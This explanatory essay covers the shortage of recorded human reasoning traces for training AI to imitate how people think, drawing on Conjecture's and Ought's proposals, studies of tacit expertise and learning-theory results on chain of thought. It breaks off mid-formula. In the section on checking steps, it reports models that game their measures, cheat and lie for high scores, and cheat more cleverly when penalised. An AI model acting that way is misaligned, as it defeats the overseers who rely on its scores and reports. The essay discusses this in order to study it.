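# The shortage of recorded human reasoning for training AI to imitate how people think

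## Imitating reasoning, and the record this requires

Process imitation means training an AI system to reproduce the steps by which people reach answers, as well as the answers themselves. It requires reasoning traces, which are written or transcribed sequences of those steps. Traces that people produce (human traces) are scarce because people publish the proof, the diagnosis or the working program, but most of the thinking behind it is never written down or is thrown away. Outcome imitation, which trains a system only on finished answers and texts, doesn't face this shortage because libraries and the internet hold mostly finished texts.

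These systems are nearly always language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training, usually on much less material, which the developers pick for a purpose.

### Why anyone wants a machine that reasons like a person

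Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, in London in 2022. Its proposal *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) called for building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A given mental function could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as the outputs matched what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for went on in the background. Conjecture was not trying to simulate neurons. It uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of modern machine learning. The plan was to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was used, much as the programming language Rust requires programmers to label code that escapes its memory checks.

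Imitating human reasoning is supposed to make an AI system's abilities predictable. Developers of large models tend to learn what a model can do only after they have built it. Conjecture noted that users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were still finding new abilities in it long after its release. Builders who assemble a system from human-like steps that they understand should be able to predict the limits of its abilities, and Conjecture wanted those limits to be about the same as a person's. Laws and workplaces implicitly rely on actors having roughly human ability. An auditor can catch a crooked bookkeeper partly because the bookkeeper cannot forge ten thousand consistent ledgers overnight. If a machine stays within such limits, existing safeguards should keep working on it. Conjecture's test was whether an emulation could replace a person in any arrangement that relies on people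 without much changing.

When in doubt, the system should also fall back on the kinds of mistake that people make, which supervisors know how to look for. Conjecture claimed only that people have long experience of where human thinking works tolerably well and where the damage it does stays limited. It did not claim that people are especially trustworthy, that their thinking would hold up under extreme conditions, or that its approach would stop a malicious user.

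People are opaque too. A chess player can recite the line of moves she calculated, but she usually cannot say why those moves, out of thirty or so legal ones, seemed worth calculating. Her choice relied on tacit reasoning, which is thinking that a person does not put into words and often cannot. Conjecture conceded in a footnote that a lot of human intuition counts as Magic by its own definition. A faithful copy of human reasoning would therefore include the opaque part, and a copy without it might play bad chess. The available reply is that human reasoning is familiar, because people have a fair idea of how their colleagues go wrong even though they cannot read intuitions off a brain. That seems right for a single mind running at human speed. But software that reasons like a person could run a thousand times faster and in thousands of copies, and nobody has experience of that.

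The other complaint, that nobody could act on the proposal, is harder to answer. Conjecture withheld nearly all technical detail because, it said, other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. One reader, commenting under Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, called the proposal a list of desiderata, not a research agenda, and said that it lacked a "how". Later documents added a little detail. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a system that follows the reasoning processes people use, with human reasoning split into explicit parts and a specific module or model for each. Somebody must first make those processes explicit, but the introduction does not explain how to do this or what material to use.

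*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) comes closest to naming the difficulty. Its example is the proof technique, a trick that mathematicians use to tackle a hard proof. Textbooks cover a few techniques, but Leahy and Alfour observe that most pass from one mathematician to another by word of mouth. They make capturing such intuitions in a form that software can reuse a major milestone of their programme. The emulation therefore depends on know-how that even mathematicians, who write down a great deal, mostly do not write down. Leahy and Alfour promised to say more another day about what human cognition is and how to achieve it in a machine. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down.

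### Checking the steps instead of the result

Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, had reached a similar position a year before Conjecture by asking what developers should give feedback on. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) places machine learning systems between two extremes. Under outcome supervision, the developer judges only the final result, and that one signal shapes every part of the system. Under process supervision, the developer gives feedback on each step.

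Ought's example of the outcome pole is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. One of its three neural networks takes a game state and a move and predicts the next state. But training adjusts all three networks jointly to predict reward, so the "state" need not correspond to anything a player would recognise on a board. Ought's example of the process pole is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

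Ought gives two reasons for preferring process. Some tasks offer no usable outcomes: a developer cannot wait thirty years to learn whether a forecast about the long-term effects of a vaccine was good. And where outcomes do exist, the system can game the measure. A capable enough system under training for high scores will at some point find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. In 2022 Ought treated this as trouble for later, since AI systems were not yet good at gaming metrics. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that it has arrived. Current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and penalising the cheating sometimes yields cleverer cheating. (The lectures in question are by Paul Christiano, to whom Ought gives much of the credit for its argument.)

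Ought's approach is to break a long task into short sub-tasks that each make sense alone, then collect human demonstrations or feedback for each one. To answer questions from published research, for instance, one network would learn to turn a question into search queries, another to pull out the relevant passages, and another to condense them, each from its own set of examples. Ought contrasts this with WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by searching the web. In Ought's description, WebGPT also divides the task into steps, but it learns whichever queries lead to highly rated answers instead of imitating human queries. It therefore doesn't need human demonstrations of writing queries, and its queries need not be ones a person would think of.

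A commenter on Ought's post thought the saving might well be worth it. The commenter argued that human supervision is limited, and may do more good if developers use it to specify the outcome better rather than to specify and improve a complicated set of modules. History partly supports this. Ought itself describes a "bitter lesson of outcomes winning", in which computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems that end-to-end training later replaced.

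Ought and Conjecture ask for slightly different things. Ought would be satisfied with a procedure that people can follow and check, such as a good protocol for reviewing medical studies, even if no reviewer ever thought that way. Conjecture wanted the steps people actually take when they think. Only Conjecture's goal strictly requires a record of thinking, although such a record would also help someone design good protocols.

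### Question, reasoning and answer

Let x stand for a question, z for the reasoning and y for the answer. Process imitation needs triples (x, z, y), but ordinary data come in pairs (x, y), such as an exam question and the answer key, a bug report and the patch that fixed it, or a conjecture and the published proof. The proof counts as y, even though it is full of steps, because those steps make up the finished argument and don't record how the mathematician reached it.

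The basic tool in either case is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a language model learns to predict a chosen set of example texts token by token. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network so as to make a quantity known as the loss small. Write p(y₁ | x) for the probability that the model gives to the first token of the recorded answer after reading the question, p(y₂ | x, y₁) for the probability of the second token after the question and the first token, and so on up to the last token, yₙ. For a pair, the loss is

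L(outcome) = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

The sum in brackets equals log p(y | x), the log of the probability of the whole answer, so a small loss means that the model finds the person's answer likely. For a triple, the model has to predict the reasoning as well, and then the answer in the light of the reasoning:

L(process) = −log p(z | x) − log p(y | x, z)

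Each term is again a sum over tokens, and the training method is the same in both cases. The second formula adds a term that nobody can compute without z.

The outcome loss is also blind to something. Suppose that a model writes out some reasoning before it answers. The probability of its giving the answer y is then a total over all the reasoning it might have written:

p(y | x) = sum over all z of p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

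Question-and-answer pairs constrain the total probability a model gives an answer, but not how that probability is divided among the lines of reasoning that could lead to it. Imagine two models that both give the recorded answer a probability of 0.9, one by reasoning as the person did and the other by a method no person would use. Their outcome loss on that example is the same, −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The second model's process loss is much higher, because it gives the person's reasoning, z, a very low probability. Answers do provide weak evidence of the method, since different methods fail on different questions, and someone with many wrong answers from one person can sometimes infer the method from them. For certain kinds of problem, there are also proofs that recorded steps make learning possible where answers alone do not.

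A low process loss means that the model writes what a person would write. The loss does not measure whether the trace is faithful, that is, whether the written steps are the ones that produce the model's answer.

### An example: 4, 7, 8, 8

In the Game of 24, a player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides four numbers, using each once, to make 24. Researchers have recorded many people thinking aloud as they play it. In a constructed example, x is 4, 7, 8, 8, and the recorded y is (7 − 8/8) × 4.

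The solver noticed that 8 × 4 is 32 and that subtracting 8 leaves 24, but then saw that she hadn't used the 7. So she kept the 4 and aimed for 6 × 4 instead, which meant making 6 from 7, 8 and 8. She did this by dividing 8 by 8 to get 1, then subtracting it from 7.

A learner that sees only x and y gets one correct expression. From thousands of such pairs, it can learn which forms of expression tend to work, perhaps well enough to play. But x and y don't show that the solver was tempted by 8 × 4 − 8 or worked backwards from 24.

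Someone might write out the solution as 8/8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. These steps are in the order one would use to check the answer, though they could pass for a reasoning trace. Hardly anybody has a reason to start with 8/8 before knowing that a 1 would be useful, and the solver thought of 6 × 4 first. A model that learns from such tidy solutions learns to begin with the right move, but gets no example of how to find it or what to do after a wrong one.

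Including the search gives the learner examples of checking that every number has been used, backtracking, reusing part of a failed attempt, and replacing a large goal with a smaller one. It also shows a mistake that the finished answer leaves out, which is forgetting a number. Forgetting a number is a very human mistake in this game, and the kind of familiar failure that Conjecture was counting on.

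### Capable reasoning without a human record

A computer can also solve the game without imitating how people think. Four numbers can be put in at most 24 orders, there are 5 ways to bracket them, and the three gaps between them allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of operations. That makes at most 7,680 expressions, which a computer can try in a moment. Such a program always uses all four numbers and finds an answer whenever there is one.

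Language models can work around the missing record in a comparable way. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, a model writes its own traces and receives a reward when the final answer passes a check. The developer needs questions and a checker, but no human z. Training makes any reasoning that earns the reward more likely, whether or not anyone has ever thought that way. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can then easily pass on the resulting traces, but the student model learns human habits of thought only to the extent that its teacher had them.

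A shortage of recorded human reasoning may therefore prevent AI from reasoning like people without preventing it from reasoning well. MuZero is good at chess, but it learned without human games, so there is little reason to expect that it plays well for the same reasons people do. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants strong play, but it defeats nearly all of Conjecture's purpose. Conjecture's argument for safety depends on the AI having familiar limits and making familiar mistakes, and training that rewards only results does nothing to preserve either.

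This workaround requires a way to check answers. A computer can instantly verify an expression in the Game of 24 or run a program against tests, but it can't check a thirty-year forecast or policy advice in the same way, and those are the tasks Ought most wanted help with. For these tasks, the outcome is missing as well as the reasoning, so a record of how competent people think the problem through could also matter for getting good answers.

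## What finished text and work records leave out

Textbooks, journal articles, worked solutions and bug reports already contain a good deal of written reasoning, and a developer looking for human traces would start there. These texts leave out some thoughts that the writer had in words and then cut, as when the solver in the Game of 24 hands in (7 − 8/8) × 4 without mentioning that she first tried 8 × 4 − 8. She could have put other steps into words, but nobody asked and she moved on. She could not report some parts of her thinking even if asked, such as why she noticed 8 × 4 first.

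Some of these omissions are easier to repair than others. If a writer's scrap paper is saved, it shows the steps she cut from the finished text. Recovering steps she never put into words requires interviewing her or recording her as she talks through the work, which costs more. Nobody has a dependable way to recover the steps she cannot report.

### Steps that writers edit away

The British biologist Peter Medawar (1964), in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, told BBC listeners that the scientific paper is a fraud because it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work. He wasn't accusing scientists of faking results. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*, date the talk to 1963.

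Medawar's example was the standard biology article. In the results section, the author pretends to have an empty mind that facts flow into, and asks whether those facts mean anything only in the discussion. Medawar argued that no experimental inquiry runs this way. A scientist starts with an expectation, which determines which experiments she runs and which observations she treats as relevant. The expectation comes from guesswork or inspiration, and she uses strict logic only afterwards, to deduce what the guess implies and test it. Medawar wanted articles to put the discussion first and scientists to stop being ashamed of where their hypotheses came from.

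Medawar took no measurements and admitted to exaggerating, but journal editors often insist on the format he described, which pressures scientists to tidy up their accounts. If he is right, articles are worse for process imitation than texts with obvious gaps, because the articles a model is trained on repeatedly present the data first and the hypothesis last, an order that hardly any scientist followed.

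Honest authors could restore part of what is missing, such as the failed experiments and the result they had hoped for. But Medawar assigned the guess itself to psychology and thought that no logical method could produce it, so a scientist might have little to write down about how she came by it.

### What people know but cannot tell

The best-known account of such knowledge is *Tacit Knowing* (1962) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy. It starts from the observation that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist knows how to balance, but she can ride just as well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it.

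Polanyi explained this by separating two ways of being aware of something. A batter attends to the ball and relies on her awareness of the bat, her grip and her muscles. She knows those particulars only through what they contribute to the stroke. If she looks at the bat instead, she misses the ball. On this account the particulars are hard to report because the skill works only while attention is elsewhere. (Whether talking while working disturbs the work is a question for studies of thinking aloud.)

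Polanyi thought judgement had the same structure as bodily skill. People recognise a face without being able to say which features they went by. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only after watching a film of him walking. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but they have to learn at the bedside what the symptoms look like in a patient. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi extended the claim to research, saying that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for an inquiry.

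The experiments Polanyi cited are more troubling for anyone collecting traces than the bicycle example. Psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but they named the wrong ones when asked which syllables those were. A sincere report can therefore be false as well as incomplete, and the person giving it can't tell.

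Polanyi accepted that some such knowledge can be made explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and the awareness he described ranges from fully conscious to quite inaccessible. He also considered the objection that people do teach skills, and answered that teaching works because the pupil makes an intelligent effort and discovers for himself what the teacher did not manage to say. Given enough examples of good diagnoses, a language model might similarly pick up regularities that no doctor has stated. But nothing requires it to fill in what doctors leave unsaid the way a medical student would, which is what matters for process imitation.

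### How much experts omit when they teach

Surgeons have estimated how much ordinary teaching leaves out by comparing what experts say when they teach with what the same experts say in cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews. In these interviews, an analyst takes an expert through a task and asks at each point what they do, what they are deciding and what would make them decide otherwise.

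In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons, known in their department as outstanding teachers, as each taught a colonoscopy to junior residents. The researchers told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory and were then interviewed. From the interviews, the researchers listed 26 essential steps and 14 or 16 decision points (the article gives both numbers), then checked the films against the lists.

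| Surgeon | Steps mentioned at all | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice. Over the years, the basic steps of a procedure become automatic and fast, and the expert loses conscious access to them. That is probably part of the explanation, but the lists include very different kinds of items. A surgeon might skip steps such as obtaining the patient's consent or checking that the equipment works because they seem obvious or happened before the filming. One of the decision points is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. The interview identified this decision but presumably did not capture the surgeon's feel for how hard is too hard.

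The percentages may also make the surgeons' accounts look more complete than they were. The lists came from the same three surgeons, so a step that none of them could report, even under questioning, was not listed and could not be counted as an omission. The study involved only three surgeons and one analyst.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a somewhat stronger design. Three experts were filmed teaching cricothyrotomy, an operation that opens an emergency airway through the front of the neck. The researchers also interviewed three other surgeons to build a reference list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts omitted on average 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. Those interviewed described 44% of the list before the analyst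 began prompting and 66% after. Even under direct questioning, an expert left out about a third of what the group knew, which is a good argument for interviewing several people.

The restored steps seem to help learners. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and residents to the usual lesson on the same operation or to one based on interviews with six trauma surgeons. Raters who did not know which lesson a learner had attended scored the group taught from the interviews at 17.75 out of 19 on a practice model, against 15.14 for the others. A written test of knowledge showed no significant difference. The comparison is imperfect because the groups had different instructors and the scoring checklist came from the same interviews. But *An Opportunity for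 Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis that also found an advantage, of 0.87 standard deviations, for instruction based on cognitive task analysis.

Sullivan and colleagues say that capturing one hour of expertise usually takes a trained analyst 30 to 35 hours, and they estimate that their own colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours.

AI researchers ran into this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, programs that gave advice in a narrow field by applying if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, had several hundred such rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, tested the program on cases and went back to the specialist whenever its advice was wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, called this process the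 bottleneck, and the problem became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

Builders of expert systems had to interview specialists to get their rules, and this was a bottleneck. Machine learning avoided it, because a system that learns from thousands of symptoms paired with diagnoses doesn't need anyone to state a rule. Training AI to imitate how specialists think brings the bottleneck back, because the examples must also contain the specialists' reasoning. This is even more demanding in one respect, because the reasoning has to be what the specialist actually used, whereas an expert system could use any rule that gave good advice.

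### Text in one order, thought in another

Even when reasoning is written down, it may appear in a different order from the one in which the writer worked through it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Thinking-Language Modeling Gap in Large Language Models* that such reordering teaches language models bad habits, because a model learns to predict each token from only the tokens before it.

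Their example is a sentence about gas: raising the temperature leads to an expansion in volume when pressure is controlled. The conclusion (call it a) depends on two premises, the temperature (c₁) and the pressure (c₂). A human reader takes in the whole sentence and combines them. But the sentence puts a before c₂, so during training the model has to predict the conclusion when it has seen just one premise. The best it can do is to average over the other:

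p(a | c₁) = sum over all c₂ of p(c₂) × p(a | c₁, c₂)

The formula assumes that the two premises are independent. Suppose that eight in ten passages about heated gas concern gas at constant pressure, which expands, and two in ten concern gas in a rigid sealed vessel, which cannot expand. Given only the rise in temperature, a well-trained model assigns expansion a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The writer was certain of expansion because they had the constant pressure in mind. Liu and colleagues conclude that text that states a conclusion before all its premises trains a model to draw conclusions from only some of the premises. If the sentence had been "raising the temperature while keeping the pressure unchanged leads to expansion", the model would have had both premises before the conclusion.

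The averaging is mathematically correct, and 0.8 is the right answer for a reader who has seen only half the sentence. It becomes a fault if the model still fails to use the second premise when it has both, and the formula alone doesn't show that it will. In real text, an earlier sentence may also have already established the pressure.

Liu and colleagues' experiments address the related problem of premises that are present but hard to pick out. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sentences such as "The manager promoted the housekeeper because she appreciated the dedication" and asked whom "she" referred to. The model was right 76% of the time with a helpful extra sentence and no distractions, but 48% of the time without the helpful sentence and with several irrelevant ones mixed in. Telling the model to restate the relevant information first usually raised the score, by as much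 as 11 points. The project page for *On the Thinking-Language Modeling Gap in Large Language Models* reports no gain or a slight loss from this instruction on some other tasks, such as questions from the American law school admission test. The results fit the theory, but the experiments tested how a finished model reads a prompt, not whether the order of sentences in the training text caused the weakness.

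It is also unclear what order people think in. Liu and colleagues model thinking as moving from premises to a conclusion. In Medawar's account, scientists guess first and look for grounds afterwards, and the solver in the Game of 24 worked backwards from 24. Medawar complained that articles put the main idea too late, while Liu and colleagues complain that sentences put the conclusion too early. Both could be right about their own material. Always putting premises first would make text more logical, but it would not make it a better record of how anyone reasoned.

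### Wrong turns and worked procedures on the web

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for signs of thinking in mathematical text used to train AI. They sampled 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. They then had a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, count four behaviours in each document: checking an intermediate result, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the goal. Checking and backtracking were infrequent, even in text selected for mathematical reasoning.

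Subgoals in a count like this are weak evidence that a page records someone's thinking. The examples of subgoal-setting given to the model included a sentence about isolating x in the first equation and then substituting it into the second, and a teacher who has known the answer for years would write the same thing. Backtracking is stronger evidence, since few authors have a reason to print an attempt they gave up on. It is scarce, as one would expect if authors clean up their work before they publish.

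Behaviours such as checking and backtracking are infrequent in web text, but the web is large enough to contain many examples. Gandhi and colleagues sorted OpenWebMath documents into those that showed the behaviours and those that hardly did, and made a training set of 8.3 million tokens from each. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on one set or the other, then used reinforcement learning to train it on Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a varying target number. With reinforcement learning alone, Llama reached about 30% accuracy, and Qwen-2.5-3B, a model of similar size that already checked and backtracked, reached about 60%. Llama did about as well as Qwen when first trained on the documents that showed the behaviours, but improved only a little when trained on the other set.

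This is good evidence that the behaviours matter for learning, but weaker evidence that the web holds usable human traces, because Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a thought and an answer before training. For the enriched set, it was instructed to make sure the thoughts contained the behaviours. Llama therefore learned from some thinking that Qwen had generated.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) make the main case that existing text is good enough. They studied which training documents a model draws on when it reasons, using two models from the company Cohere with 7 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones, they ranked 5 million documents by influence. Influence is an estimate of how much the probability of the model's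 response would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training.

The 500 documents that most influenced a model's response to a factual question contained the answer for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, they almost never did, even when the answer was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show how to solve that type of problem, often with formulae or code, and a document that influenced the answer to one question usually had a similar influence on others of the same type. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the models had learned procedures from text rather than looking up answers. They suggest that developers may not need examples of every case if they have good demonstrations of procedures across many tasks.

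But the questions were easy. They covered two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, and linear equations, and the researchers chose types of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. People also write these procedures down in full, because the procedures are what they are teaching. No comparable text explains how to choose a promising approach to an unsolved problem. A formula for the slope of a line also doesn't record anyone's thinking. It would be more useful to Ought, which wanted steps that people can follow and check, than to Conjecture, which wanted the steps people take.

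*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) extends the argument to checking and backtracking. Reinforcement learning on mathematics reliably makes models do more of both, and the paper hypothesises that this is easy because models have already seen these skills in pretraining, where mathematical data is plentiful. The low counts are compatible with this hypothesis. As Gandhi and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it. A small share of a huge corpus may be enough for a model to learn to do that.

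### Records made while the work is going on

Records written before anyone knows how the work will turn out keep more of the process. In an online forum, someone posts a problem and what they have tried, others suggest causes, and the first person reports back that a suggestion failed. The thread preserves the failed attempts in order. But each post is still a finished text written for strangers, the reasoning is split among several people, and the person who posts the solution has often seen the problem before and already knows the answer.

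A laboratory notebook belongs to one person or team, and its dated entries include failed runs. It may even record what the scientist expected to find, which Medawar found missing from published papers. But notebooks tend to record what the scientist did more fully than why, and few ever leave the laboratory.

Programmers save their work in commits, each of which is a set of changes to the code with a short message. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon suspecting the database, adds lines that print what the program is doing, discovers that two servers are set to different time zones, and changes one line. The commit contains that line and perhaps the words "fix time zone bug", but not the earlier suspicion or the steps that led to the fix. Public code repositories hold enormous numbers of commits, which AI developers can collect almost for free, and a long series of them does show how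 a program grew. But programmers often tidy this history by merging or rewriting their commits before sharing them.

A document's revision history records more than the finished text does, including paragraphs the writer later deleted. Comparing the drafts shows when she changed her mind, but the reasoning that led from one draft to the next is still missing and has to be inferred.

Keystroke logs capture nearly every change a writer makes between drafts. *ScholaWrite* (2025) is a dataset of keystrokes from ten graduate students in computer science who were writing papers for AI conferences in Overleaf, an online editor. The researchers recorded every keystroke through a browser extension and labelled each one with the intention behind it. Correcting a misspelt word, for instance, was labelled "fluency".

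Such a log preserves false starts and the order of composition, and it barely disturbs the writer. If she stops for forty seconds and then deletes a paragraph, the log records the pause and the deletion but not the objection that occurred to her. The labels don't record it either, because they name the purpose of an edit and are partly the researchers' inferences about what she was thinking. Ten students from one field at one American university are also a narrow sample of how people write.

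Recording software on an employee's or contractor's computer also records the screen and mouse, showing which windows the person opened, what they read and in what order they did things. This record is close to ideal for developers of agents that operate computers, because much of routine office work is a sequence of visible actions. It is also cheap per hour, because the people are working anyway. However, the software captures passwords and clients' private details too, and people may work differently when they know they are being watched.

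Work records leave out the most where the work consists of judgement. When a claims handler at an insurer looks at a file for a minute and rejects it, the recording contains the file, the time spent and the click, but not the reason. An employer could estimate how much is missing by asking a few handlers, straight after a decision, what had settled it, then checking whether anyone could have worked that out from the recording alone.

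## What recorded steps teach that answers do not

A developer can train a model using only an insurer's files and decisions. With enough examples, the model may approve and reject nearly the same claims as the insurer's claims handler did. But it could reach those decisions in a quite different way, because different reasoning can lead to the same answers.

Collecting more answers may not show how a person reached them. Someone adding 27, 38 and 43 can start with the units, start with the tens, or round 38 up to 40 and take off 2 at the end. All three methods give 108, so if she makes no mistakes, even a million of her totals won't show which one she used.

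Recorded steps show the method used to reach an answer. They can also make the right answers easier to learn, and most theorems about recorded steps concern only this second benefit. In those theorems, success depends on the learner's final answers, which is a lower standard than Conjecture's.

### Finding the hidden bits

Learning theorists often study the value of steps with a puzzle called parity. The input is a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if a secret set of k positions in the row holds an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees many rows with their answers and has to work out the answers for new rows.

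Suppose n is 8 and the secret positions are 2, 5 and 7. In the row 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, those positions hold 1, 1 and 0. That makes two 1s, so the answer is 0. A trace could record whether the count of 1s is odd (1) or even (0) after each secret position. Here the trace is 1, 0, 0. A solver could take the three positions in any of six orders, and for any row, all six would give the same answer.

With 32 bits and 16 secret positions, there are 601,080,390 possible choices of positions. Any two choices disagree on exactly half of all rows, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 36 examples, the chance that any wrong choice is left is below 1%. A few dozen answers are therefore almost always enough to identify the secret positions, but finding them takes an enormous search. A choice with 15 of the 16 positions right gives the correct answer half the time,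 the same as a choice with none right, so a learner that makes small changes and keeps those that improve its score can't tell when it is close.

Running totals let the learner find the secret positions one at a time. If the solver always works from left to right, the first total is the bit in the first secret position. The learner compares it with each of the 32 positions and keeps the one that matches in every example. The total changes at the next step only if the second secret position holds a 1, so the learner can find that position, and each later one, in the same way. This takes at most 16 × 32 = 512 comparisons, and 16 examples are enough for the same 99% confidence. The steps roughly halve the number of examples needed, but they cut the search by a factor of more than a million.

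Leaving out steps makes the search larger again. If the trace gives the total only after every second secret position, the learner has to search among 496 pairs of positions.

| The trace gives the running total after | Candidates to check, at most |
|---|---|
| every secret position | 512 |
| every 2nd | 3,968 |
| every 4th | 143,840 |
| every 8th | 21,036,600 |
| the 16th only (the answer) | 601,080,390 |

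These counts apply to a learner that tries candidates one by one. A programmer who knows that the rule is a parity can write each example as an equation and solve about 40 of them together by elimination, without seeing any recorded steps. But parity is hard for learners that work from averages over many examples, including many variants of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

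In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved a version of this for a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and updates an internal state. The network had to find the parity of the bits at secret positions, which made up half the row. The traces gave the parity of pairs of these bits, then of pairs of pairs, up to the answer. With these steps, the number of training updates needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the row's length. Without them, the network does hardly better than chance unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

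The negative half of the result covers only full gradient descent, which computes each update from all the data. Developers normally use small random batches instead, and other researchers have shown that this method can learn parities from a specially constructed starting point. Still, the gap seems to be large in practice. Wies and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the 32-bit puzzle. A transformer learned it easily with the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates.

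During training the network always sees correct earlier steps, but in use it has to build on the steps it generated itself. Wies and colleagues show that its error rate on the answer is at most the sum of its error rates on the steps. With 15 steps and one error per thousand at each, the answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

### Guarantees for different learners

Wies and colleagues extended their result to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can carry out any such computation. If the trace lists each gate's output in order, every step depends on only a few earlier ones, and the recurrent network can learn the whole computation efficiently. Without the steps, some of these problems can't be learned in polynomial time, assuming either that certain encryption methods are secure or that certain random logic puzzles are hard. Neither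 assumption has been proven.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, considered an even simpler learner, the linear predictor, which chooses the next token by a weighted sum over the earlier ones, with separate weights for each place in the trace. It can't compute the parity of two bits if it goes straight from question to answer, but when trained on full traces, it can approximate anything a computer can work out efficiently. Malach also trained a small network with no attention (the mechanism by which transformers relate distant tokens) to multiply four-digit numbers, with every step of the school method written out. The network got 96.9% of the products exactly right, the same as a transformer about nine times its size.

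A program can easily print the steps of long multiplication. But Malach's theorem guarantees only that a suitable set of traces exists, and he warns that long traces may be hard or impossible to get. He proposes measuring how many tokens of reasoning a learner needs, alongside examples and computing time. Shorter traces make each step harder to learn, as in the table above. If each step combines k bits, the trace for a parity shrinks to about n/k steps, but the time to learn a step grows roughly as (n/k)ᵏ for learners that work from averages.

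Language models use the same weights for every token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, studied learners of this kind, in which one fixed rule produces each token from the text so far and the last of T tokens is the answer. Let d be the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, a standard measure of how flexible the set is. (It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign 0s and 1s in every possible combination.) Let ε be the error rate that the developer will tolerate. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the number of examples that suffices is

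answers only: T × d / ε

with traces: d × log T / ε

For a trace of 1,000 tokens, T is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 7. For some sets of rules, the number of answers needed does grow in proportion to T. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) then showed that the log T is unnecessary, so with traces the number of examples need not grow with length. It also found that with answers only, the number can grow at almost any rate from zero to linear, depending on the set of rules.

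Traces are not guaranteed to reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If the set of rules is finite, a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of its size is enough with or without traces. Joshi and colleagues think the greater benefit may be in computing time. A trace of T tokens breaks into T ordinary exercises, each with a known input and a known next token. For rules that compare a weighted sum of recent bits with a threshold, they prove that traces let a learner finish in polynomial time. They also prove that this is impossible without traces if a well-studied class of circuits is hard to learn, which would follow from the security of RSA encryption.

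Process imitation needs a guarantee about the steps as well as the answer. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, provides one by requiring the learner to reproduce the entire trace, so that one wrong token makes the whole attempt wrong. The number of examples is still of the order

(D + log(1/δ)) / ε

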